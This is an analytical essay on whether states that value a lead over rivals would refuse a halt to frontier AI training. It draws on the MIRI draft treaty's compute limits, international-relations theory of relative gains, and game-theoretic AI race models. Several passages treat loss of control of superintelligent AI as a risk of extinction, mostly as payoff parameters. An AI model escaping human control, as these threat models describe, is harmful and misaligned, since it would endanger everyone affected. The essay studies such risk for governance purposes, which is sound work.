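# Relative military advantage and absolute sufficiency in valuing frontier AI

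## Public AI models and two ways of valuing a better one

Security officials can value a military technology by whether it does a job well enough or by how far it exceeds what a rival has. The difference has become important for artificial intelligence (AI) because several companies publish powerful models that anyone can download, so every state with enough computing hardware can start from the same level. A government that values AI by its lead over rivals may refuse to stop training more capable models, even when the public ones already do everything its armed forces need.

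### Open models and frontier models

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a training program adjusts until the model gives good answers. Anyone can download, run and adapt the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access over the internet. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, keeps its leading models closed, but it announced the open-weight gpt-oss family in August 2025, according to the OECD's *AI openness*. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026.

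A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, and its developer usually keeps it closed. Frontier training is meant to produce a model more capable than any that exists. The best open-weight model sets a public baseline of capability, available to every state that can run it. That baseline is below the frontier. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported a British government analysis that put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

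A state that wants to limit AI could give up training new frontier models, using existing ones, or adapting public models to its own purposes. Adapting a model usually means training it further on special data, such as military documents, at a small fraction of the original cost. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explained in *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* that a defence ministry might want to do this because it can run an open model on its own computers, retrain it on government data, and let several contractors compete to maintain it. CSIS wrote when GPT-4 was still a leading closed model, but these reasons concern control and maintenance, so they do not depend on which model is best this year.

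Proposals to limit AI differ in what they would stop. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on systems above a limit on computing power. Under its draft text, states would also have to prohibit the possession and use of such systems, civilian or military. A ban on frontier training alone would be much less restrictive, since armies could keep using and adapting the systems they already have.

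### Sufficiency and advantage

A capability can be valued by whether it meets a task's requirements (absolute sufficiency) or by how far it exceeds a rival's (relative advantage).

Suppose an army uses a model to translate captured documents and needs 95 of every 100 sentences to be correct. If the enemy downloads the same model, the army's translations remain just as accurate. Suppose the army also uses a model to search software for flaws. Either side can exploit a flaw in the other's network until the other repairs it. If the army's model finds flaws a month before the enemy's does, the army has that month to break into the enemy's network and repair its own. If the enemy's model becomes equally fast, the army loses that month. The army's model still has some value, because without it the army would face an enemy that finds every flaw first.

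Let *c* be a state's own capability, *r* its rival's, and *s* the capability a task requires. Under absolute sufficiency, value depends only on whether *c* ≥ *s*. Under relative advantage, it depends on *c* − *r*. If a new public model raises *c* and *r* by the same amount, *c* − *r* does not change, so a state that values only relative advantage gains nothing. A state that values sufficiency still gains if the model raises *c* from below *s* to *s* or higher.

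Many military tasks mix the two. A model that recognises vehicles in drone footage needs a certain level of accuracy, but last year's level is no longer enough if the enemy changes its camouflage and builds better decoys, perhaps with AI of its own. In the notation above, *s* rises with *r*. Even translation mixes the two slightly, because an enemy with a better translator can read more of the documents it captures from the army, although the army's translator works as well as before.

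In a weaker form of relative valuation, a state wants to avoid falling behind but does not insist on being ahead. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a joint statement that took this position on cyber defence, issued by a coalition of technology companies that included Microsoft, NVIDIA and Meta. The companies argued that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable capability to detect and respond to the threat. Some of these companies publish open models or sell the chips that run them, so they had a commercial interest in the conclusion. Still, they asked only for parity, which a public model could provide as long as the attackers have nothing better.

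### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published a detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues believe that superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. The halt would last until researchers could build superintelligence safely, potentially for decades.

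The draft sets its limits in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that computers carry out during training. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that inspectors can estimate the amount of computation before a training run starts, while nobody can measure what a model can do until it exists.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
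|---|---|
| New training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| New training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring |
| New training below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Further training of an older model above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Use of models that existed before the agreement | Free to continue |

These limits are well below the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and that the larger gpt-oss model took about 5 × 10²⁴. A training run at the 10²⁴ limit would cost around a million dollars. A signatory therefore could not train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 from scratch, although it could still download the original. MIRI defends the low limit as a margin of safety, since nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs.

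A limit on computation alone would not stop progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to about a third each year as researchers improve their methods. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, makes the same point about computing limits in general. The MIRI draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Owners of more than 16 high-end chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

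People could keep using most existing applications, including current versions of services such as ChatGPT, and the coalition's technical body could permit larger training runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The rules for open-weight models partly reflect what Scher and colleagues consider enforceable. They accept that nobody can prevent the use of models whose weights are already public, but they think governments can prevent large modifications. The limit on further training, 10²³ FLOP, is about a fortieth of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1. That leaves room for many kinds of military adaptation, though any run above 10²² FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The draft allows less intrusive checks for data centres that matter to national security, including military ones.

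The draft also permits the continued use of closed frontier models. A country whose companies held the best model on the day of signature could keep using it, and its rivals could not legally train an equal. Yet Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. These points are compatible because the United States would keep any better models it already had but lose the ability to move further ahead.

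### The argument against stopping

The case that relative advantage rules out a halt can be put in four numbered premises, the last of which is also the conclusion:

1. Public models give every rival the same baseline.
2. A state's security depends on its lead over its rivals.
3. Only frontier training gives such a lead.
4. Forgoing frontier training is therefore unacceptable, even if public models suffice for every operational task.

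Measurements are most directly relevant to the common baseline. Test results can show how good the best open models are, but not whether every state gets the same use from them. Large models need specialised chips, and MIRI staff argue that a state with few of them could not run high-end models at a competitive cost. States also differ in adoption capacity, meaning the money, organisation, data and skill that a military needs to turn a technology into performance. The baseline also depends on companies continuing to publish their models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) raises the possibility that governments will encourage openness up to some level of capability and protect the most advanced models as national security assets.

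The claim that security depends on a lead is harder to test. International relations theory offers reasons why states might care about their rank, and formal models of AI races show what follows if they do. The history of arms limits shows whether governments have accepted equality or inferiority in other weapons. Militaries' statements and purchases can show how they value AI, but not whether they are right. Trying to gain a lead can also be dangerous. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence in which rivals sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance. If rivals would do this, a state might be safer keeping a small lead than trying for a large one.

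Premise 3 is the easiest of the four to attack because it contains the word "only". Studies of past wars can show how often the side with better technology won, and how often the side that used similar technology better did. There is also a technical objection. *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, published in April 2026, claims that frontier capability does not require large pre-training runs, the first and usually most expensive stage of training. On this view, much of what users experience comes from later training, which a state could apply to a public model. The paper also cites a projection by Epoch AI, a research group, that GPT-6 would probably return to larger pre-training runs, so the claim may hold only for a time.

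Even if the claim is correct, it weakens premise 3 less than it seems to. Later training that makes a public model better than every existing model is still frontier training by the definition given earlier, and the MIRI draft limits it too. Narrow advantages are the stronger objection. An army that adapts a public model to its own radar data might beat a rival at reading radar without having the best general model. If many military leads are this narrow, a state could skip frontier training and still get ahead.

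The conclusion also depends on a fourth premise, that the lost lead would matter more than whatever the state gained by stopping. A government that took the risk of extinction as seriously as Scher and colleagues do could accept the first three premises and still reject this one. Official documents and opinion surveys can show how governments and publics weigh the loss against the gain, but they cannot settle how large the danger is.

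### Stopping alone and stopping together

Unilateral restraint means that one state stops frontier training while its rivals continue. Reciprocal restraint means that rival states stop together under agreed terms. The four-premise argument is much stronger against unilateral restraint, and even people who want a halt accept much of it. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause. MIRI staff expect that the second-placed country would then continue as before. Their main fear is that somebody would still build superintelligence, but a defence ministry that cared only about rank would reach the same conclusion about stopping alone.

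Reciprocal restraint also takes away the rival's means of getting ahead, so a state that cares a great deal about relative advantage can still sign an agreement if it prefers the present gap to the risk of losing a race. The leader and the follower may see this choice quite differently. Finke writes that the incentives to join may depend sensitively on the gap between the leading state and the next, which he puts at about seven months between the United States and China. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the proposed agreement to a defensive military alliance, in which former rivals join forces against an urgent common threat. The comparison works only if both governments see such a threat, and Scher and colleagues conceded that in mid-2025 neither was worried enough to agree to a halt.

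An agreement also has to deal with breakout, a secret or sudden return to frontier training by one of its parties. Withdrawal rules affect the response window, the time the other parties have to respond before the breakout becomes decisive. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives a notice period of 12 months, during which a departing state must help ensure that it cannot go on to build superintelligence. Finke recommends only four months because he is concerned with the members' relative position. He imagines a country outside the agreement obtaining enough chips to match the members, and notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. With a longer notice period, the members might not be free to resume training in time to stay ahead.

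## Theory: when a lead over a rival matters to a state

Since the late 1970s, scholars of international relations have argued about whether a state will turn down a deal that would benefit it because the other side would benefit more. They call this the problem of relative gains. Most of the argument concerned trade and alliances, but it bears on the premise that a state's security depends on its lead. If states always care about rank, the leading state will always have a reason to reject a halt to frontier training. If they care only under some conditions, an agreement might be able to change those conditions.

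### Why a partner's gain can be unwelcome

Kenneth Waltz set out the realist position in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He started from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states to protect them. Waltz argued that when an insecure state is offered a deal that would help both sides, it has to ask who will gain more, because the partner could later use a larger gain to harm it. This fear remains even when both sides would benefit greatly.

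Neoliberal institutionalists, a rival school, accepted that anarchy makes cooperation harder but thought the main obstacle was cheating. They often used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. When the same players meet repeatedly, the threat of future retaliation can deter cheating, and international institutions can help by exposing it.

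Joseph Grieco answered this school in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). He argued that its members had misread realism, because a state may fear even a partner that keeps every promise. He wrote a state's utility as *U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *V* is its own payoff, *W* is the partner's and *k* is the state's sensitivity to the gap between them. Grieco expected *k* to be larger when the partner is an old adversary and when the deal concerns security. He also thought states mainly want to stop others from getting ahead, a more modest aim than domination.

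Showing that repeated play supports cooperation does not answer Grieco. In *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, a blog post on teaching the debate, Miller (2024) notes that one cannot dismiss the realist claim with a simple cooperation game, because a realist can convert the game's absolute payoffs into relative ones. The dispute is then about why states would care about the gap between their gains.

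### Powell: the concern comes from the chance of war

In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991), a political scientist at Berkeley, proposed that a rival's lead can matter to a state that doesn't value being ahead for its own sake. The states in his model care only about their own welfare, and he varied the constraints they face. They first decide whether to cooperate economically, which may leave one richer and so better placed to win a war. Each then decides whether to attack, knowing that war is costly. If the cost is high enough, neither attacks, and a partner's larger gain does no harm. If the cost is low, the same gain becomes dangerous and cooperation breaks down.

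In a hypothetical example, states A and B each earn 7 now without cooperation, while with it A earns 12 and B earns 8. Later, they split a prize of 20 equally if they stay at peace, but the winner takes it all if they fight. A state's chance of winning equals its share of their combined present earnings.

If the two states cooperate, A's chance of winning a war is 12 out of 20, or 0.6. A can then expect 12 of the later prize from attacking, minus the cost of war, while peace gives it 10. A therefore attacks if war costs it less than 2.

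| | War costs each side 1 | War costs each side 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Does A attack after cooperating? | Yes | No |
| B's total if it cooperates | 8 + 8 − 1 = 15 | 8 + 10 = 18 |
| B's total if it refuses | 7 + 10 = 17 | 7 + 10 = 17 |
| B's choice | Refuse | Cooperate |

B wants as much as possible for itself in both columns. It rejects a deal that would raise its present earnings from 7 to 8 when war is cheap, but accepts the same deal when war is expensive. An observer might conclude from the rejection that B dislikes seeing A get ahead, and from the acceptance that B cares only about absolute gains.

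An equal deal can fail for the same reason. Suppose both states would earn 9 by cooperating, but A can cheat and earn 12 while B falls to 6. Cheating would raise A's chance of winning a war to two thirds as well as increasing its income, and B has to consider both effects before it signs.

Powell (1996) later put the condition for war more generally. In his model, the probability of war depends on the disparity between the distribution of power and the existing division of benefits. When the disparity is small, fighting would produce roughly the existing division, so it is not worth its cost. In the example, A has 60 per cent of the power but only 50 per cent of the prize. By fighting, A can expect to gain another 10 per cent of the prize of 20, or 2, so it stops wanting to attack once war costs 2.

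For AI, this reasoning depends on how much a better model improves a state's prospects in a conflict and how much the state would lose by using force. An open war between nuclear powers would be so destructive that even a large lead might not make it worthwhile. A state would lose far less by breaking into a rival's computer networks. A state that follows Powell's logic would therefore worry most about a rival's lead in finding software flaws, and hardly at all about one in translating documents.

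### Two states or many

In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Duncan Snidal (1991) accepted that states might seek relative gains but disputed how much this would affect cooperation. He found that seeking relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, but matters much less if the situation was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with, and less still when there are more than two competitors.

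A state that cares only about how its gain compares with the average gain of all the others can have a good reason to cooperate when there are more than two states. If there are only two and a deal gives each of them 10, the first state's relative gain is zero. If there is also a third state that stays outside the deal, the other two gain 5 on average, so the first state comes out 5 ahead. If the first state refuses and the third takes its place, the first gains nothing while the others gain 10 each, which leaves it 10 behind.

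Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) set out their disagreements in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*. Grieco charged that Snidal's assumptions let Snidal avoid the realist argument. He found Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other important reasons for states to be sensitive to relative gains. Snidal replied with a further proof that his result about the number of states did not need the assumptions Grieco objected to. Powell argued that it is useful to try different assumptions about preferences and constraints.

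If Powell is right that states worry about each other's gains because of the threat of force, inspections and better defences can reduce that worry. Some of it will remain after the threat has gone if Grieco is right that it has other sources too. It is hard to tell who is right by observing governments, because the states that worry most about each other's gains are usually also the ones that might fight.

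Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, argued against Snidal that states compare percentage gains. If a state with 100 units of power and a state with 50 each gain 10, the difference between them stays at 50, but the smaller state has grown by 20 per cent and the larger by only 10 per cent. Mosher also pointed out that the number of states usually rises because one of them breaks up, as the Soviet Union did. The successor states are smaller, so a given gain is a larger percentage for each of them. He found that, under these assumptions, relative gains can still inhibit cooperation under many conditions as the number of states grows.

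Mosher's point changes how a leader would view better public models. If a leader at 120 and a follower at 100 both gain 10 from a new open-weight model, the leader is still 20 ahead, but its ratio to the follower falls from 1.20 to about 1.18. A leader that measures its lead in percentages would therefore see it shrink slightly.

Snidal's result may also not hold when cooperation means giving something up, because he assumes that the members of a deal gain and outsiders do not. If the United States and China stopped frontier training, they would forgo capability while other countries remained free to catch up, so having more rivals would make a two-state halt less attractive to a government that cared about rank. This matters little while the other countries are far behind, but it would matter more as they closed the gap during the halt, which is one reason for a coalition to want limits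 on countries outside it.

### Military strength without war

In Powell's 1991 model, a lead is valuable because a state might attack, but a lead can also be valuable when neither side does. Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) models two states that decide in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms help a state deter attacks or take territory, and they also influence how the two sides settle other disputes. For example, a stronger state might get better terms over a sea boundary without fighting.

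Both states could save money by agreeing to arm less. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, found that they can cut arms only to a limit, which he called the war constraint. Below that limit, one state could gain by rearming quickly and attacking.

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, extended this model and wrote out the payoffs for a simple version. Each state has resources of 1 in every period and spends *a* of them on arms. The two share disputed issues worth *v* equally as long as there is peace. An attacker wins with probability *p*, and winning is worth *w* per period after the costs of war. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a state puts on the next period compared with the present one. Rearranging their payoffs, a state prefers peace to attacking when

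δ(1 − *a*) + *v*/2 ≥ *p* × *w*.

Higher spending on arms reduces the left side, because a state that has to pay for a large army forever gets less out of peace. Fearon identified a feedback loop in which arming to deter makes the status quo less valuable, so a state needs even more deterrence to keep its rival from attacking. Lower spending is also dangerous once states can choose their arms, because an attacker that suddenly builds up its forces gains a larger advantage over a weakly armed opponent, which raises *p*. The war constraint is the point at which further cuts would make such an attack worthwhile.

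In an earlier draft, *Arming and Arms Races*, Fearon (2011) modeled the limit with two states that can each add one unit of arms per period. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least *m* times as many arms as the defender. If *m* is 3, the states can stop at one unit each, since a state that secretly added another would have only twice as many arms as its rival. If *m* is 2, they have to build two units each, and if *m* is 1.5, they have to build three.

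In this model a small lead can be harmless. Suppose a state needs at least 1.5 times its rival's forces to win, and the two states have five units and four. The leader cannot win yet, but it could if it reached six while the follower stayed at four. The follower can prevent this by building a fifth unit, because six against five is below the required ratio. Fearon found that when building is cheap or the states are patient, the follower almost certainly builds and the leader almost certainly does not, so they tend to return to equality. The follower needs enough strength to prevent a successful attack, which can be less than parity.

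Under a halt to frontier training, the war constraint means that a low common level of AI is safe only if a state would not gain by breaking out of it. A state that advances 20 points from a common level of 100 has 1.2 times its rival's capability, while the same advance from a common level of 20 gives it twice its rival's capability. An agreement that also removed existing models could therefore be more fragile than one that left the public baseline in place. The 2023 proposal for a global compute cap would remove existing systems above its limit.

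The constraint is less severe for AI than for arms in general, partly because AI is only one part of military strength. A halt would leave armies, navies and nuclear weapons as they were, and a state that got 20 per cent ahead in AI might improve its overall chances in a war by much less than 20 per cent. The parties can also make breakout slower. In Fearon's draft, states can safely stop at a lower level when each can build less before the other reacts, so the MIRI draft's plan to keep large numbers of chips in monitored facilities would permit a lower common level.

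The value of a lead also depends on whether attack or defence is easier. Bressler and colleagues found that extra arms improve a state's chances most when neither attack nor defence has an advantage. If attack is overwhelmingly easy, striking first matters more than having slightly better forces, and if defence is overwhelmingly easy, the defender usually wins anyway. They also warn that governments have often misjudged this balance, usually by overestimating how easy attack would be.

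### The rivalry coefficient

A concern with a rival's capability can be written into a state's utility directly. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, do this when they discuss competition between countries. In the notation used earlier, where *c* is a state's own capability and *r* is its rival's, the utility is

*U* = *c* − ψ × *r*.

The rivalry coefficient ψ is the weight a state gives to its rival's capability, counted as a loss. A state with ψ = 0 ignores its rival and always wants more capability for itself. A state with ψ = 1 cares only about the lead. A state with ψ above 1 would accept a loss to itself to inflict an equal loss on its rival.

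Grieco's formula is a special case of *V* − ψ*W*. Collecting its terms gives (1 + *k*)*V* − *kW*, and dividing by 1 + *k* gives *V* − ψ*W* with ψ = *k*/(1 + *k*). A sensitivity of *k* = 1 gives ψ = 0.5, and *k* = 4 gives ψ = 0.8. ψ stays below 1 however sensitive the state is, so the states Grieco describes would always welcome an equal gain for both sides.

Powell's argument suggests that ψ depends on circumstances. In the example above, when war costs 1, an extra unit for A lowers B's expected total by 0.4 and an extra unit for B raises it by 1.6, so near that point B behaves as if ψ were 0.25. When war costs 3, a small extra gain for A does not affect B, so ψ is zero. A treaty that made attacks more costly or less likely to succeed could lower ψ without changing what either government wants.

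The choice of *c* also matters. Catalini and colleagues argue that the scarce resource in an economy with highly capable AI will be people's ability to check its work. If the same is true in a defence ministry, a better model adds less to *c* than its test scores suggest, because officers cannot safely act on unchecked results.

#### An illustration

This hypothetical example comes from none of these authors. Without an agreement, frontier training takes state A to a capability of 140 and state B to 120. Under an agreement, both stay at the public baseline of 100. Let *R* be the value to each state of avoiding risk and cost through the agreement.

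Without the agreement, A's utility is 140 − 120ψ. With it, A's utility is 100 − 100ψ + *R*, so A accepts if *R* is at least 40 − 20ψ. By the same calculation, B accepts if *R* is at least 20 − 40ψ. If B signs but cheats and reaches 120 while A stays at 100, A's utility is 20ψ lower than if B had complied.

| ψ | Lowest *R* that A accepts | Lowest *R* that B accepts | A's further loss if B cheats |
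|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | −20 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 10 | −40 | 30 |

A negative number means that a state would accept the agreement even if joining it meant some other loss. As ψ rises, both states ask for less, because each cares more about the capability its rival gives up. A state that cares only about its lead (ψ = 1) asks for half as much as one that ignores its rival and wants only the best model it can get. In this linear case, a state that cares more about its lead asks for less in return for reciprocal restraint, but it also loses more if its rival cheats.

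The result depends on what B would have done otherwise. If B could not have advanced beyond 100 anyway, A would give up 40 without reducing B's capability. A would then need *R* to be at least 40, whatever its ψ, so a leader that believes its rivals cannot advance further has little reason to bargain with them.

A also needs a larger *R* to accept if B might cheat. Suppose B cheats with probability *q*, A does not respond, and A loses all of *R* when B cheats because frontier training by anyone creates the danger. A then accepts if *R* is at least 40/(1 − *q*) − 20ψ. For a state with ψ = 1, the required *R* rises from 20 with no cheating to about 33 when *q* is 1/4 and 60 when *q* is 1/2. Monitoring can therefore matter more than the exact strength of the relative concern.

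The terms can make acceptance easier for one party and harder for the other. Suppose that A may keep using a closed model with a capability of 110, as the MIRI draft would allow, while B stays at 100. A now accepts if *R* is at least 30 − 20ψ, which is 10 less than before. B accepts if *R* is at least 20 − 30ψ, which is 10ψ more than before. A therefore has a reason to hold out for this concession, and B has a reason to resist it.

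Such haggling can delay a deal that both sides want. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* treats disagreement over terms as an obstacle separate from cheating. If states expect to live with an agreement for a long time, the threat of future retaliation makes it easier to enforce. They also have more reason to bargain hard at the start, since a bad deal will hurt them for years. A halt intended to last for decades would have both effects.

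### When a threshold or a small lead decides

The linear formula treats every point of a rival's capability as equally harmful, but this is not true of many military tasks. Under absolute sufficiency, a state that needs a capability of 90 loses nothing from an agreement that caps capability at 100, even if B cheats.

The required standard may instead rise with the rival's capability. Suppose each state needs at least 90 per cent of what its rival has, and meeting that standard is worth 50. Without an agreement, A has 140 and B has 120, so A meets its standard of 108 but B falls short of its standard of 126. Under the agreement, each has 100 and needs 90, so both meet the standard. B gains 50 by signing and A loses nothing, so both accept if *R* is positive.

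A can still lose if B cheats, but the loss comes all at once. If B rises to 111, A still meets its standard and loses nothing. If B reaches 112, A needs slightly more than 100, falls short and loses the full 50. In this case, inspectors could miss small violations without harming A, as long as they caught B before it passed the threshold.

The conclusion changes if a state insists on being ahead. Suppose A requires 110 per cent of its rival's capability. Without an agreement, A needs 132 and has 140, so it meets that standard. If an agreement holds both states at 100, A needs 110 and falls short. A now gives up the full 50 by signing, so it will sign only if *R* is at least 50. The linear result therefore holds when states want to avoid falling too far behind, but not when the leader wants a margin of superiority that it would have without an agreement. Two states cannot both have such a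 margin, so no equal ceiling would satisfy them.

A contest decided by a small lead has a similar effect. Suppose a prize of 100 goes to whichever state is more than 5 points ahead, the states share it equally if neither is, and capability has no other value. If A is certain to win the race, it expects 100 without an agreement and 50 with one, so it accepts only if *R* is at least 50. Doubling the prize doubles the *R* that A requires. In this case, a stronger relative concern means the leader gives up more by accepting reciprocal restraint, which is the opposite of the linear result.

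A is seldom certain to win. If its chance of winning the race is *p* and B wins otherwise, A accepts an agreement when *R* is at least 100*p* − 50. It demands an *R* of 40 if its chance is 90 per cent, 10 if its chance is 60 per cent and nothing if the race is even. Overconfidence can therefore prevent an agreement. If each state believes it has a 70 per cent chance, each demands an *R* of 20, although at least one must be wrong.

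Cheating is also far more dangerous when a small lead decides the outcome. B could take the whole prize by advancing only from 100 to 106, and A would lose its half. In the linear case, A would lose only 6ψ from the same advance.

Fearon's 2011 draft gives the corresponding result for an arms race. As the ratio needed for victory approaches 1, the states must build more before they can safely stop. They stop at 11 units each when the required ratio is 1.1, and at 101 when it is 1.01. If any lead is enough for victory, they build in every period and never attack, so both pay for a permanent race that benefits neither.

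Better monitoring lowers these numbers in proportion. If a state could add only a tenth of a unit before its rival responded, and the required ratio were 1.1, both could stop just above one unit. At a common AI level of 100, the agreement would be stable at the same ratio as long as neither side could get 10 points ahead within the response window. At a ratio of 1.01, a one-point lead would be enough to make it unstable.

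These calculations assume that each advance adds a fixed amount. If each advance instead multiplies capability, say by 1.2, a state that broke out would have 1.2 times its rival's capability whether both started at 100 or at 1,000. Both could safely stop at either level if victory required a larger ratio. If victory required less, racing to a higher level would not make them safer, and they would have to shorten the time in which a breakout could go unanswered.

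## Models of AI races: who gains and who loses if frontier training stops

A state's gain from avoiding an AI race (*R* above) depends on how likely the race is to end in disaster, how large the winner's prize is and how likely the state is to win it. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the first formal model of these trade-offs. Developers in their model can move faster by skimping on safety. Competition encourages them to do so, and knowing how far a rival has got can lead them to skimp more. The model caps a developer's loss from a disaster at the value of a safe victory. Later models remove that cap, which can give even a selfish state a reason to stop.

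### Two views of the same choice

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the case for racing before they criticise it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that is at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. Supporters of racing think that AGI is possible soon and that whoever controls it alone can dominate everyone else. They also think that national security depends on who builds it first, and that a rival state is racing or soon will be. On these assumptions, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma, and both race.

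*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from similar assumptions and reaches the opposite conclusion. If AI could overwhelm any army, a rival might attack a state to stop it from completing such a system. The state might also lose control of the system, or the few people in charge of it might seize power at home. A state that races alone therefore runs serious risks even if nobody overtakes it. Katzke and Futerman call the resulting game a trust dilemma.

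| Payoff to a state | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

If its rival holds back, a state in the prisoner's dilemma gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. In the trust dilemma, it gets 2 by racing and 10 by holding back. If the rival races, the state does better by racing in both games.

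The trust dilemma therefore has two stable outcomes, and each state's choice depends on what it expects of the other. With the payoffs in the table, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the chance would have to be more than one in two. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough. That follows if mutual restraint is worth much more than a race, but they chose the payoffs for illustration.

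They also describe a case in which a state builds superintelligence although it knows the danger. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a system they build, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they do not. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, they will go ahead. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building one to less than 10 per cent would reverse the decision.

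The two games differ mainly in what a state expects if it races and its rival does not. A government that felt sure it could control the system and deter an attack on its data centres would still see a prisoner's dilemma.

### How bad a loss of control would have to be

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how costly a loss of control must be before stopping serves a state's own interest. They published the work in May 2026 as a preprint, without peer review. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Racing makes a state faster, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control, which is disastrous for both. The best choice depends on four quantities:

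- The capability gap is the leader's advantage in developing superintelligence, including its computing power, research progress and economic size.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of lost control, *C*, is the harm from an uncontrolled system, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty reflects how little anyone knows about whether superintelligence is possible and what it would take. More uncertainty makes the result depend less on the gap.

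The 15 per cent comes from surveys of AI researchers. Roussel and colleagues cite one of more than 2,700 researchers, in which between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction or permanent loss of control. Median estimates for extinction alone are often around 5 per cent, so 15 per cent is a judgement about a wider range of disasters. The formulas also use the same number to set how much speed a state gains by racing, so changing it affects both the risk of disaster and the incentive to race.

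The following thresholds come from putting low uncertainty (0.1 on the paper's scale) and a winner-takes-all prize (*W* = 1) into those formulas.

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | A mutual pause is stable if *C* is at least | A mutual race is stable if *C* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 73% | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 88% | 3.6 | 1.4 |

Roussel and colleagues distinguish four situations, all of which occur in this table. If the states are equal and *C* is 1, both race because each fears the other's victory more than a disaster (Preemption). If *C* is 5, a pause and a race are both stable (the trust dilemma). If *C* is 10, each state pauses even if the other races (Safe Harmony). The fourth situation, Subversion, requires a large gap between the states. When the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning and *C* is 2, the leader pauses because it will probably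 win anyway, while the follower races because cutting corners is its best hope of overtaking.

In this winner-takes-all case, a government that considered defeat by a rival as bad as losing control of AI would have a *C* of 0. Both states would then race in every row. The argument for a pause in this model therefore depends on leaders thinking that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be considerably worse than a rival's victory. Roussel and colleagues believe that governments are coming to this view, and point to open letters, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. But setting up a safety institute costs little and does not show that a government would give up a possible victory.

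The model also makes pausing easier than a lasting halt would be. If both states pause, one of them still eventually wins, safely, and the leader remains more likely to win. Under an agreement meant to last decades, the leader would have to give up winning or at least wait a very long time for it. The model has only two states, which each choose once, and Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states would make a pause harder to sustain.

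### How open weights change the race

Open weights could narrow the capability gap, because a follower can start from a strong public model. Roussel and colleagues describe near-equality as the point where the temptation to race is greatest. In the table above, this is true of the leader, which would respect a mutual pause even if *C* were 0 when it has an 88 per cent chance of winning, but needs a *C* of 1.6 when it has a 50 per cent chance. The follower is more tempted to race when it is far behind. It then needs a *C* of 3.6, compared with 1.6 when the two are equal, because a state with a fair chance of winning safely has less reason to cut corners.

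Open weights could also reduce the winner's advantage. If a company published a model as good as the winner's within months, the winner would have less time to exploit its lead. For two equal states, lowering *W* from 1 to 0.7 halves the *C* needed for a stable pause, from 1.6 to 0.8. Open weights would not reduce the advantage if the winner could do irreversible harm to its rival before the public model arrived.

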